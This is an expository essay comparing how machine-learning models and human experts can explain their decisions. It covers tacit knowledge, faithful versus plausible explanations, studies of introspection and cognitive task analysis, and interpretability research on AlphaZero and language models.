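# Explaining machine-learning decisions and human expertise: what can be put into words, and what is enough for a non-specialist

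## What is being compared?

An explanation of a decision is information that helps someone understand how it was made or whether it was right. People have always asked each other to explain their decisions, and since the spread of machine learning (building computer programs that learn a task from examples), they also ask for explanations of what programs decide. The decisions of skilled people and trained programs are both hard to explain, for partly overlapping reasons.

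A dermatologist may recognise a rash at a glance. When the patient asks how she knows, she mentions the colour and the sharp edge. Both remarks are true, but they are also true of other rashes that she would never confuse with this one, and a student who has memorised them still cannot do what she does. When a bank's computer model refuses a loan application, the applicant may also ask why. The bank's engineers can print every number in the model, but after reading the printout they still cannot tell him.

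### How a model learns

A model of this kind is a mathematical function. It takes in numbers that describe a case (income, debts, years at the same address) and returns another number, such as the estimated chance that the applicant will fail to repay. Its parameters are adjustable numbers that set how much each input counts and how the inputs combine. Developers typically start with roughly arbitrary parameters and a set of examples, here past loans for which the bank knows whether the borrower repaid. The training procedure runs an example through the model and measures the error by comparing the output with what happened. It then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the error, and shifts the parameter a little in that direction. In symbols, a parameter *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the error and η is a small number that sets the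 size of the step. The procedure repeats many times, and the developers stop once the errors are small.

Nobody writes down a rule for granting loans. The developers choose the form of the function, the examples and the measure of error, and the rule is whatever the final parameters compute. In a very simple model, a person can still read the rule. If the output is a weighted sum of three inputs, three parameters show what each input contributes. A neural network (the type of model behind most recent systems) chains a very large number of such sums, with a transformation after each, so a single parameter affects many different kinds of cases. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) contrasts such networks with older "symbolic" systems, whose programmers stored the rules explicitly, so that an outsider with access and enough skill could read them. The individual parameters of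 a network generally do not match rules one to one.

Watching what the model does will not settle the matter either. Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers fit the rule that pointy ears mean cat and the rule that slit pupils mean cat equally well. Only its answer for an odd animal, such as a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils, would distinguish the two rules. Budding also describes a similar real case, studied by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, in which an image model labelled pictures of horses correctly because every horse picture in its training set carried a watermark. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the tests had not revealed the problem.

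Opacity is the condition of a decision process whose working the person who wants to understand it cannot follow. For neural networks, Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, locates the trouble fairly exactly: people do have access to the operations, but there are too many to survey, and a single operation does not stand for anything that a person has a concept for. Secrecy can produce opacity too. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, counts a model as a "black box" both when observers cannot get at its insides and when they can but the insides are too complex to interpret. Opacity is always opacity to someone, and the dermatologist's skill is opaque to her patient and, in part, to herself. (Some researchers have concluded that human and machine decisions are equally opaque, which *Explainable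 AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes.)

### Tacit and explicit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that a person can put into words, such as the fact that London is in the United Kingdom. Tacit knowledge shows in what a person does, but they cannot fully state it. Common examples are riding a bicycle and kneading dough. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell", and a survey, *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), describes the contrast as one between showing and telling. The dermatologist can still explain part of what she knows, and it may be possible to explain more of it than she can. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that a language model (a program trained to predict the next word of a text) produced explanations from experts' behaviour that helped novices more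 than the experts' own explanations did.

Budding argues that large language models can have tacit knowledge in a technical sense worked out by the philosopher Martin Davies, in which something inside the system guides its behaviour as a rule would, though no one has stored the rule anywhere. Davies himself denied that neural networks qualify, and it is controversial whether such a structure should be called "knowledge". The comparison between the dermatologist and the loan model doesn't depend on settling this, because both perform a task and we lack a statement of how either does it.

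### Cause, justification and teaching

Someone who says "Explain your decision" may be asking for a causal account, a justification, or teaching. A causal account describes what produced the decision. A justification gives reasons why the decision was right or permissible, whether or not those reasons produced it. Teaching enables the listener to do the task too.

What causes a decision can differ from what justifies it, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) shows. A tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for a Chancellor to introduce it. But a corrupt Chancellor may introduce it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The benefit to the company then explains why she introduced the tax, even though the fall in obesity justifies it. Explaining can also mean teaching. Mittelstadt cites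 the philosopher Carl Hempel's observation that people also "explain" how to bake a Sacher torte or repair a radio, and that nobody who asks for this wants a scientific account of causes.

Suppose the bank's engineers establish that the applicant's postcode pulled his score below the cutoff. This is a causal account of the refusal, but not a justification. If the postcode works as a stand-in for ethnicity, it may be what makes the refusal impermissible. Or suppose the bank shows that his debts exceed the limit in its published lending policy. This would justify refusing him even if the model had given his debts no weight. The printout of parameters is in one sense a complete causal account, because anyone with enough patience could use it to recompute the score by hand, but it would not teach the applicant to judge who will repay a loan.

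The same distinctions apply to the dermatologist. A biopsy that confirms her diagnosis justifies the treatment but doesn't show what she saw in the rash. She can teach a student by having him sit with her through many patients and correcting his guesses until he recognises the condition, though neither of them can say how he does it. The loan model also learned from examples and corrections. A researcher who tracked the dermatologist's eyes might find that the edge of the patch determines her judgement. That would be part of a causal account, but telling the student to "look at the edge" may not help him, because he has not yet learned to see the edge as she does.

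With people, the requests are easy to confuse because one sentence often answers two of them. A loan officer who says "I refused him because his debts were too high" reports both what moved her to refuse and what she thinks counts in favour of refusing. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that the methods researchers use to explain models cannot do both. On one of the views Graff considers, a reason shows a decision in a good light from the decider's standpoint, and a black-box model has no recognisable concerns or beliefs that could make up a standpoint. Graff would therefore class the output of these methods with causal explanations, and warns that people who take it for the model's reasons may form false expectations and perhaps rely on the model too much. Other philosophers defend the opposite view. Treating the output as causal seems safer for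 a lay reader, since "postcode" offered as a reason sounds like a policy that somebody at the bank considered and adopted.

### One decision or the whole skill

Researchers call an explanation local if it covers one decision ("Why did you refuse me?") and global if it covers a whole system ("How does your model judge applicants?"). Mittelstadt notes that a person can take in a whole model only if it is fairly simple, with few inputs and few interactions between them, whereas a local explanation may only need to name a single influential value. But a simplified description that fits this applicant and people much like him can be wrong about everyone else. The dermatologist can likewise be asked why she took this patch for psoriasis or how she tells skin conditions apart. A student needs an answer to the second question, and explaining one diagnosis does not provide it.

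Most explanations of complex models are post hoc, meaning that they are produced after the decision, either by a separate procedure or by the decider. The dermatologist's remark about colour and edge is also post hoc. A feature attribution assigns each input an amount by which it raised or lowered the output. For example, the debts lowered the score a good deal and the income raised it slightly. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as smaller debts that would have got the applicant the loan. A self-explanation is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer.

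### Faithful, plausible and partial explanations

Any of these can be wrong about how the decision was made. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader, faithful or not. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept confusing the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to show that judge. It is also easy to produce, because developers can train a second model on explanations written by people and attach it to the original model. Its explanations will sound right, but nothing guarantees that they match what the original model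 computed.

In the loan case, the bank might tell the applicant that his income was too low. He would find this believable, but it would be false, because the decision was based on his postcode. In the case of the horse pictures, "This is a horse because there is a watermark in the corner" sounds absurd, but it was the faithful explanation and the one the developers needed.

An explanation can help people without being faithful, so checking whether it helps does not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an extreme, invented case in which a system highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to its answer. When the answer is correct, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon find the punctuation suspicious and make better decisions, although the highlighting bears no relation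 to how the system reached any answer. People also cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that such tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary by task and model. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask how much is enough for the use at hand. Plausibility is easier to achieve. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that current language models tend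 towards it, and that training on people's ratings of answers may be one cause. Human explainers have a similar tendency. In a companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people explain in order to teach and to assign blame, but also to persuade.

A partial explanation gives some of the factors or workings behind a decision and omits the rest. Nearly every explanation is partial. People who explain the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* by the failure of its O-ring seals leave out the astronauts' earlier careers and almost everything else about the launch. Ordish, Brigden and Hall (2020), in *Black box medicine and transparency*, rightly say that "partiality is not falsity", because such an explanation is one part of the truth. But a partial explanation can still mislead. If the bank tells the applicant about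 his debts, which counted a little, and omits his postcode, which counted a lot, everything it tells him is true, but he may spend a year paying off debts to no effect.

### Who the non-specialist is

A non-specialist (also "lay reader" or "lay user") is a person without training in machine learning who uses a model's output or is affected by it. They may be an expert in another field, such as a dermatologist who uses a diagnostic model.

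One kind of non-specialist is the person the decision is about, such as a loan applicant. Mittelstadt points out that an explanation complete enough for engineers to debug the system would be useless to the applicant, who wants to know which parts of his financial history counted most. If he plans to contest the refusal, he will also want a justification for it.

Another is the user, such as a doctor or a loan officer, who has to decide whether to follow a model's advice in a particular case. Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable it is. Appropriate reliance is stricter, and means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Buijsman stresses that an accurate system leads to accurate decisions only if its users rely on it appropriately. Calibrated trust is not enough for this. Suppose a model is right nine times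 in ten, and a doctor follows it nine times in ten but picks the exceptions at random. Her trust matches the model's reliability, but most of the advice she rejects is correct.

Another non-specialist is the citizen who has to judge whether a hospital or a court should use such a system at all. This citizen needs to know what the system generally bases its decisions on and whether its use is justified, rather than the reasons for a single decision. Ordish and colleagues cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill's warning that the aim should be trustworthiness, and that seeking people's trust without it is pernicious. They also doubt that one explanation can serve everybody, since a regulator checking that a medical device is safe may need a very different explanation from a patient in the clinic.

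## How much of their skill can human experts put into words?

Michael Polanyi thought that everybody is in the dermatologist's position much of the time. His main example, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), was recognizing faces. A witness may be able to pick out one face from a thousand without knowing how to describe it. The police can help her convey some of what she remembers by giving her pictures of noses, mouths and hairlines from which to build a likeness. But she has to match each picture against her memory, and she can't say how she does that.

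Polanyi argued that skilled people have trouble listing the details they rely on because relying on a detail means attending to something else. A man hammering in a nail relies on the feel of the handle against his palm, but he attends to the nail. A pianist who starts to watch her own fingers may lose her place.

Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell could mean that people usually fail to state what they know, or that nobody could ever state it. Only the weaker claim holds for his own example of cycling. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he gave the rule by which cyclists stay upright. They steer towards the side on which they are falling, and for a given angle of lean the curvature κ of their path has to vary with their speed *v* as κ ∝ 1/*v*², so a slow rider must turn much more sharply than a fast one. A physicist can state this rule, but hardly any cyclist knows it, and learning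 it doesn't help anyone to ride.

Gilbert Ryle had already argued, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), that we should expect this. He distinguished knowing that something is so (that a bishop moves diagonally) from knowing how to do something (play chess well), and he argued against the idea that a person acts intelligently by first consulting a rule and then applying it. A chess player can consult rules well or badly, since she has to pick one that suits the position. If picking well required consulting a second rule, picking the second would require a third, and she would never make a move. At some point she must act well without consulting a rule. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing a truth, namely that a certain way of riding is a way for you to ride. But they added that you have to grasp this truth in a practical way, which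 you would not normally do just by reading it. A teacher trying to put a skill into words is therefore not much better off on their view than on Ryle's.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist of science Harry Collins distinguishes relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. These categories can help identify which parts of the dermatologist's knowledge a persistent interviewer could get her to put into words.

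Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people happen not to share, perhaps because they are keeping it secret, assume the listener already has it, or have never noticed that it matters. In the 1970s Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser and found that nobody succeeded from written sources alone. The builders needed contact with someone who had a working laser, partly because neither side knew which details the other was missing. People can state any given piece of this knowledge when asked the right question, but nobody could ask all the questions at once.

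Somatic tacit knowledge, such as the cyclist's balance, lies in the body and the brain. Scientists can make it explicit, as in Polanyi's formula, and engineers can build a machine that balances by following the formula. People can't ride that way because they can't calculate fast enough. Collins suggests that if bicycles fell over much more slowly, as they would in very weak gravity, people might be able to ride by following instructions.

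Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Besides balancing, a cyclist in traffic has to know what a driver's glance means and who gives way in practice, and this differs between countries and changes over time. People learn it by living among others who have it. Collins saw no way to make this knowledge explicit, since any list of conventions would leave out how to apply them to a new situation. Further effort to put expertise into words should therefore recover relational knowledge. It may produce a description of somatic knowledge that a learner cannot use directly, and on Collins's view it will fail with collective knowledge.

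### What surgeons leave out

Experts who teach their skill are at least trying to tell all they know, and researchers have counted the steps they leave out. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes how researchers filmed three experts at the University of Southern California teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers then interviewed the three using cognitive task analysis, a family of methods in which an analyst takes an expert through a task and presses for what she knows and decides at each point. They also interviewed three more surgeons this way, drew up a full list of 46 steps, and checked the lessons against it.

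On average, the lessons left out 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge (71 per cent), 14 of the 27 actions (51 per cent) and 3.6 of the 5 decisions (73 per cent). The experts told their students how to carry out only 13 per cent of the actions on the list, so they mentioned many actions without explaining them.

In the interviews, the experts described 20 of the 46 steps unprompted and a total of 31 after the analyst prompted them. A good part of what they had first omitted was therefore relational, meaning that questions were enough to bring it out. Even with prompting, they left out about a third of the steps.

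Three people and one operation are a very small sample, and a single item can greatly change a percentage based on five decisions. The list is also an imperfect measure. A surgeon who doesn't mention a step may do it differently from her colleagues or think the students already know it. But the list can include only what at least one surgeon managed to say. Anything that none of them could put into words isn't counted as an omission, so the true shortfall could be larger than the percentages suggest.

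An expert may forget to mention a decision that she makes at every operation. LearnLab's *Cognitive task analysis*, an encyclopedia entry from an American centre for research on learning, quotes an explanation by Richard Clark and Fred Estes. They think most of an expert's knowledge consists of procedures that have become automatic, so she no longer notices the steps. Watching her work doesn't solve the problem, because some critical decisions come up so rarely that a trainee may never see one.

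The extra words seem to help learners. LearnLab describes an experiment in which one group of new doctors learned to insert a catheter into a central vein from a lecture built on task analyses of two experts. Another group heard an expert explain the procedure from memory. Both groups had equal practice time, but the first later needed fewer attempts with the needle on real patients and less help from the supervising physician. In a course on repairing radar systems, trainees whose lessons came from task analysis solved more than twice as many faults as those on the old course. The entry also cites a pooled analysis of seven studies with a very large average effect (1.72 standard deviations), but that figure compares learners before and after training. It mostly shows that they learned a lot, and provides little evidence about whether they would have learned less from an ordinary lesson.

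### A skill that turned out to have a rule

Sexing day-old chicks is a favourite example of a skill that nobody can explain. Egg producers want only the females, but the comb that makes a cockerel recognisable does not appear until about a month after hatching. Professional sexers therefore open each chick's vent and look inside for about half a second. They sort about a thousand chicks an hour and get more than 98 per cent right. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that they often claim to have no idea how they decide, and quotes one who saw nothing there "but I knew it was a cockerel".

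Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what chick sexers see. Biederman had looked at a published set of photographs on and off for almost two decades without being able to tell the males from the females. He and Shiffrar asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Carlson circled a swelling the size of a pinhead that sexers call the bead. Once they knew where to look, the psychologists noticed that the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. They drew the two shapes for Carlson, who agreed that the difference distinguished the sexes.

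They then tested the rule on students and staff at two universities who knew nothing about chicks. The participants judged 18 photographs, half of them of males. Those at Santa Cruz then spent about a minute reading a single sheet that told them where to find the bead and what shapes to expect, and their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent. The 16 people at Buffalo, who took the test twice without the sheet, went from 59 to 54 per cent, so a second look at the pictures doesn't explain the gain. Five professionals, who had worked full-time for an average of 24 years, scored 72 per cent.

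The novices did not become expert chick sexers by reading instructions for a minute. The photographs came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. Weighting the scores by how often each type occurs raises the professionals to 84 per cent and the instructed novices to 90, but the professionals still score well below what they achieve at work. There they can press on a live chick's bead and watch its shape change, and none of them had ever worked from pictures. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their novices could match the professionals on the job, since the novices had not learned to handle a chick at all.

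The experiment shows that part of the skill could be described briefly, but the trade was not using that description to teach beginners. None of the sexers remembered seeing a diagram of the two shapes during training. They had learned by sorting live chicks while an expert checked the results. They did say that they looked for the bead, and some called males "round" and females "pointy", but they stressed the need to learn a great many "types". One sexer counted 45 for each sex.

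There is some evidence that professionals actually use the rule to decide. Before instruction, novices' accuracy on each picture correlated only weakly with professionals' (0.21), but afterwards the correlation was strong (0.82). In one photograph the angle makes a hollow bead look like a bulging one, and all five professionals called that chick a male, as they would if they were going by the bead's shape. But Biederman and Shiffrar suspected that professionals handle the rarest chicks by matching them to remembered types. Sexers estimated that they took about two and a half months to reach 95 per cent accuracy and two to six years to reach their best. The short rule covers most of what they learned in those first months and much less of what they learned later.

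Horsey concludes from such cases that experts work from specific cues, even though they feel that they recognise a thing as a whole, and that they cannot observe this process in their own minds. His best evidence comes from reading. Practised readers believe that they take in words at a glance. Yet in experiments, people who were shown the word "rows" and asked whether it was a flower often said yes, which suggests that they were converting letters into sounds without knowing it. Horsey also describes bird-watchers who gathered to identify a distant wader whose general look was new to all of them. When it came closer, they saw that it was a very common bird that had lost its tail.

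### Are the reasons people give the real ones?

Experts leave things out when they explain their skill, and the reasons they do give may also be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people readily endorse any explanation of their own behaviour that sounds right. If so, Carlson's agreement with the drawing is weak evidence by itself.

In their best-known experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When the experimenters asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

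In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some pairs were meant to influence later answers. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. These pairs doubled the share of such answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide is the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the experimenters suggested that the pairs had influenced them, about a third agreed that they probably had. For some words, however, many more students agreed than the pairs could have influenced.

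Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a judgement by asking what would plausibly cause such a judgement, much as an onlooker would, rather than by looking inward. Their explanation is right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. In a test that supports this, students read a passage from a novel, some with a description of a baby's filthy crib and others without it. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who had not read the description predicted almost exactly the same effect, so reading it gave the others no advantage in explaining their reaction.

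The effect of position shows up only across the group, so an individual shopper can still claim that she chose her stockings for the knit. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving mistaken reasons. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

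People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 such rounds (13 per cent), and in at most 26 per cent by the most generous count. Having unlimited time to choose made them more likely to notice, but seeing less similar faces did not. When they missed the swap, they mostly went on to explain a choice they had not made. Some named features that only the wrong face had, so those features could not have been why they chose. Others described the face they had actually picked. One person, shown a woman who was not smiling, praised her smile, so some trace of the original choice remained. Independent raters found the reasons for swapped choices as emotional, detailed and confident as those for real ones.

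In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), the same team looked more closely for differences between explanations of swapped and real choices. The 80 new participants detected 27.5 per cent of the swaps. The team encouraged some of them to talk for up to a minute, compared the wording of 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 explanations of real ones, and found very few differences. A listener therefore cannot tell an invented reason by how it sounds, and the same difficulty comes up with language models that report on themselves. The result doesn't prove that people also invent the reasons they give for real choices.

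### When can people's reports be trusted?

These experiments have drawn a good deal of criticism, some of it from the experimenters. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though most of their predictions about what would influence people also failed. They also acknowledged that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that a factor that doubles the frequency of an answer may not be its most important cause. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that participants may have said what they thought the experimenters expected, and that the results did not hold once one allowed for this.

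A more recent reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that researchers have confused a decision process with its psychological causes, and introspection with reasoning or remembering afterwards. In the stocking experiment, for instance, a shopper might correctly report that she compared the four pairs and came to prefer the last, without knowing why the last appealed to her. On this reading, her ignorance of the cause doesn't count against introspection, because introspection was never supposed to reveal it. This may well defend introspection, but it is less help to the patient or the loan applicant who asks what caused a decision.

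The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports under certain conditions, which *The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) summarises. People should speak while they work, because they forget and fabricate afterwards. They should say what they are thinking and not try to explain it. What they report should already be in their short-term memory as words, which excludes thinking in pictures and any process that has become automatic.

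Russo and colleagues tested these limits on 24 students with four tasks, comparing students who worked in silence with students who thought aloud. Talking made no significant difference to accuracy on anagrams or on visual pattern puzzles, although Ericsson and Simon's theory had led the experimenters to expect it to hurt performance on the puzzles. It lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when students added three-digit numbers in their heads. Ericsson and Simon had foreseen this risk because the task already fills short-term memory. But talking raised accuracy by 20 points when students chose between two gambles, where the theory predicted no change. Accounts that students gave immediately after solving a problem showed substantial forgetting or fabrication in all four tasks, at least when measured against what students said while working. They concluded that researchers should check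 such reports each time they use them and not rely on theory to establish that they are valid.

So even defenders of verbal reports would not vouch for the dermatologist's answer to her patient, because she is explaining her diagnosis after making it, and years of practice have probably made the process automatic. Thinking aloud should work better for the slow part of her job, such as weighing two possible diagnoses in a puzzling case.

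It is less clear how far the stockings and the faces bear on experts. Nobody trains for years to choose between identical stockings, and there is no correct answer about which face is prettier. A dermatologist learns from biopsies whether her diagnoses are right. But a biopsy gives her no feedback on whether she has described her own reasoning correctly, so she could become very good at diagnosis without getting any better at explaining it. (Whether people's poor knowledge of their own reasons excuses opacity in machines is a separate question.)

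### Drawing the guidance from behaviour

If experts forget to mention what they do and misreport why, one remedy is to study what they do instead of what they say. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, by Cho and colleagues, tries this with school mathematics. It uses recorded online lessons in which a pupil makes a mistake, and each mistake is paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and turned their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the recorded exchanges to GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. It produced an eight-step guide.

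They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, gave each person one of several guides or none, and had each reply to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. Without a guide, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. With the guide from the interviews they scored 0.43 points below the experts, and with the guide from the recorded exchanges they scored 0.09 points above them. Each estimate is uncertain by about 0.7 points either way, but the difference of 0.52 points between the two guides was statistically significant.

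Almost all of the gain was in how caring the novices' replies were, and the two guides did not differ significantly in how useful the replies were. The model's guide told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and to end with encouragement. About 60 per cent of the novices who used it opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The experts' guide listed encouraging the pupil as one of ten strategies.

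Experts are able to say "Start by praising the effort". In Collins's terms it looks relational, a habit so ordinary that the interviewed tutors didn't emphasise it. Another of the team's tests also suggests this. When GPT-4o itself wrote the replies, a page of general tips from a college tutoring centre made them even more caring than the guide drawn from the experts' behaviour did. But replies written with the guide scored 0.4 points higher on usefulness than those written with the general tips.

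GPT-4o both wrote the guide and marked the replies, so it may have favoured its own advice. Cho and colleagues repeated the marking with Grok, a model from another company, and got similar results. They also had eight experienced tutors rate 40 replies. The tutors' rankings matched GPT-4o's closely for caring (a correlation of 0.79) but less closely for usefulness (0.54). Usefulness arguably matters more to a pupil who can't multiply, but the study didn't measure whether pupils learned more.

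In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how much of people's judgements of quality would remain unexplained after a search for every rule that words can express. Their data cover 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts, such as which scientific papers get accepted or which stories readers vote for. For each of 42 tasks, they had search programs propose criteria that might explain the judgements, such as economy of language. They trained one model to predict the judgements from a text's scores on those criteria, and a second model that was also given the text. If the second model predicts better, the difference measures what people respond to but the criteria miss. Since a longer search might have found more criteria, they also estimated the value of the undiscovered ones from how often the search was still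 finding something new.

By this measure, words capture at least 85 per cent of people's preferences in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, though in some mathematical tasks as much as 26 per cent was left over. The largest remainders were in creative writing and peer review. The remainder also tended to be larger where more people took part in the judging (a correlation of 0.46), as one would expect if Collins is right that some knowledge belongs to communities. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the remainder is tacit knowledge. Judging a story is easier than writing one, so the share of a writer's skill that words can capture may well be smaller. A language model also had to be able to apply the criteria, so a standard that an editor could explain to a colleague but not to the model would count as impossible to put into words.

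## How much of what a model has learned can researchers put into words?

Researchers who study a surgeon's skill rely mostly on what she says and does. Scanners and electrodes can record only a small part of the activity in her brain, which has about 86 billion neurons and some 100 trillion connections. Researchers also cannot return her brain to an earlier state, so when they repeat a question, she remembers the first time they asked it.

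Engineers can examine a model much more closely. They can record every parameter and every number it computes on the way to an answer. They can run the same case a thousand times, or change one internal number and keep everything else the same. If one of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had been a model, engineers could have rerun the choice with the stockings in a different order to see whether position affected it.

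Even with all this access, researchers may not understand the model. Reading out a billion parameters at one per second would take more than thirty years, and large language models have many billions. Single parameters also don't match rules or concepts one to one, so researchers can't look in one place for "debt" or "king in danger". Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, quotes researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who compare the situation to understanding aviation about as well as the Wright brothers did while already flying 747s.

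### Looking for a concept

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model from its inner workings. Suppose researchers want to know whether a chess program registers that a king is in danger. They feed it many positions, half of them with the king in danger, and for each one record the activations *z* (the intermediate numbers) at one layer of the network. They then look for a list of weights *v* that makes the weighted sum *v*·*z* = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + … high when the king is in danger and low when it is not. Finally, they test *v* on new positions. If it still sorts them correctly, the activations contain the information.

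In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in a program that had learned the game by playing against itself, without training on any human games. They found many strong correspondences between those concepts and what the program had learned.

But a network can contain information that makes no difference to its output. An early layer of the bank's model might carry the applicant's postcode and the later layers might ignore it. Researchers therefore alter the activations or parameters that seem to carry the concept and check whether the output changes as expected. Budding describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues found where a language model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and edited the model to put the tower in Berlin. The edit also changed related text, so when the model described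 a walk to the tower, the route went past the Brandenburg Gate.

Budding takes results like this as evidence that a model can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. Observing her cat-and-dog classifier could at best show which rule describes its answers, whereas intervening on a model can test whether a structure inside it produces its answers. Tacit knowledge in this sense helps explain what causes a model's behavior, but doesn't justify it. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and the location of one tower is a tiny part of what a language model has learned.

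She also points out that such a structure could be tacit in two senses. It may just take a lot of work to find, in which case researchers can state the rule once they find it, or it may have no meaningful description even in principle. The second possibility depends partly on the vocabulary available, since a structure that can't be described in everyday language might be describable in specialist terms.

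### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess players have had centuries to develop a specialist vocabulary, and AlphaZero plays better than any of them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts in the program that human players lacked and teach them to four grandmasters.

They couldn't begin with labelled examples, because nobody had names for what they were looking for. Instead they used AlphaZero's search. Before it moves, the program explores many possible continuations, and the record shows which line of play it preferred and which it rated lower. The researchers looked for weights *v* that scored the preferred line at least as high as the inferior one at every step,

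*v*·*z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*,

where *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations in the two lines. (If the point of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.) Many lists of weights can satisfy these conditions, so they took the one with the smallest total size, ignoring signs. This tends to set most of the weights to zero and keeps the concept simple.

The method produces many candidate concepts, some of which apply to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers taught them to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A further filter removed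 27.1 per cent of the rest, because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. Fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates remained.

Each grandmaster first tried 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Out of 12 puzzles, one grandmaster went from 0 to 5 correct, another from 4 to 7 and another from 3 to 5. The fourth solved 6 of 16 before and 7 of 15 afterwards. Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

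In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further up the board to provoke a pawn move, then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The seemingly minor pawn move exposes Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade players normally avoid, and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster described another idea in the same group as useful but "not natural".

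The improvement is encouraging, but its cause is unclear. Schut and colleagues report no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary AlphaZero positions, although they made that comparison with the weaker program. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have simply learned to look for odd moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but argue that players this good look for odd moves anyway. They describe the study as a proof of concept, which seems right given that only four people took part.

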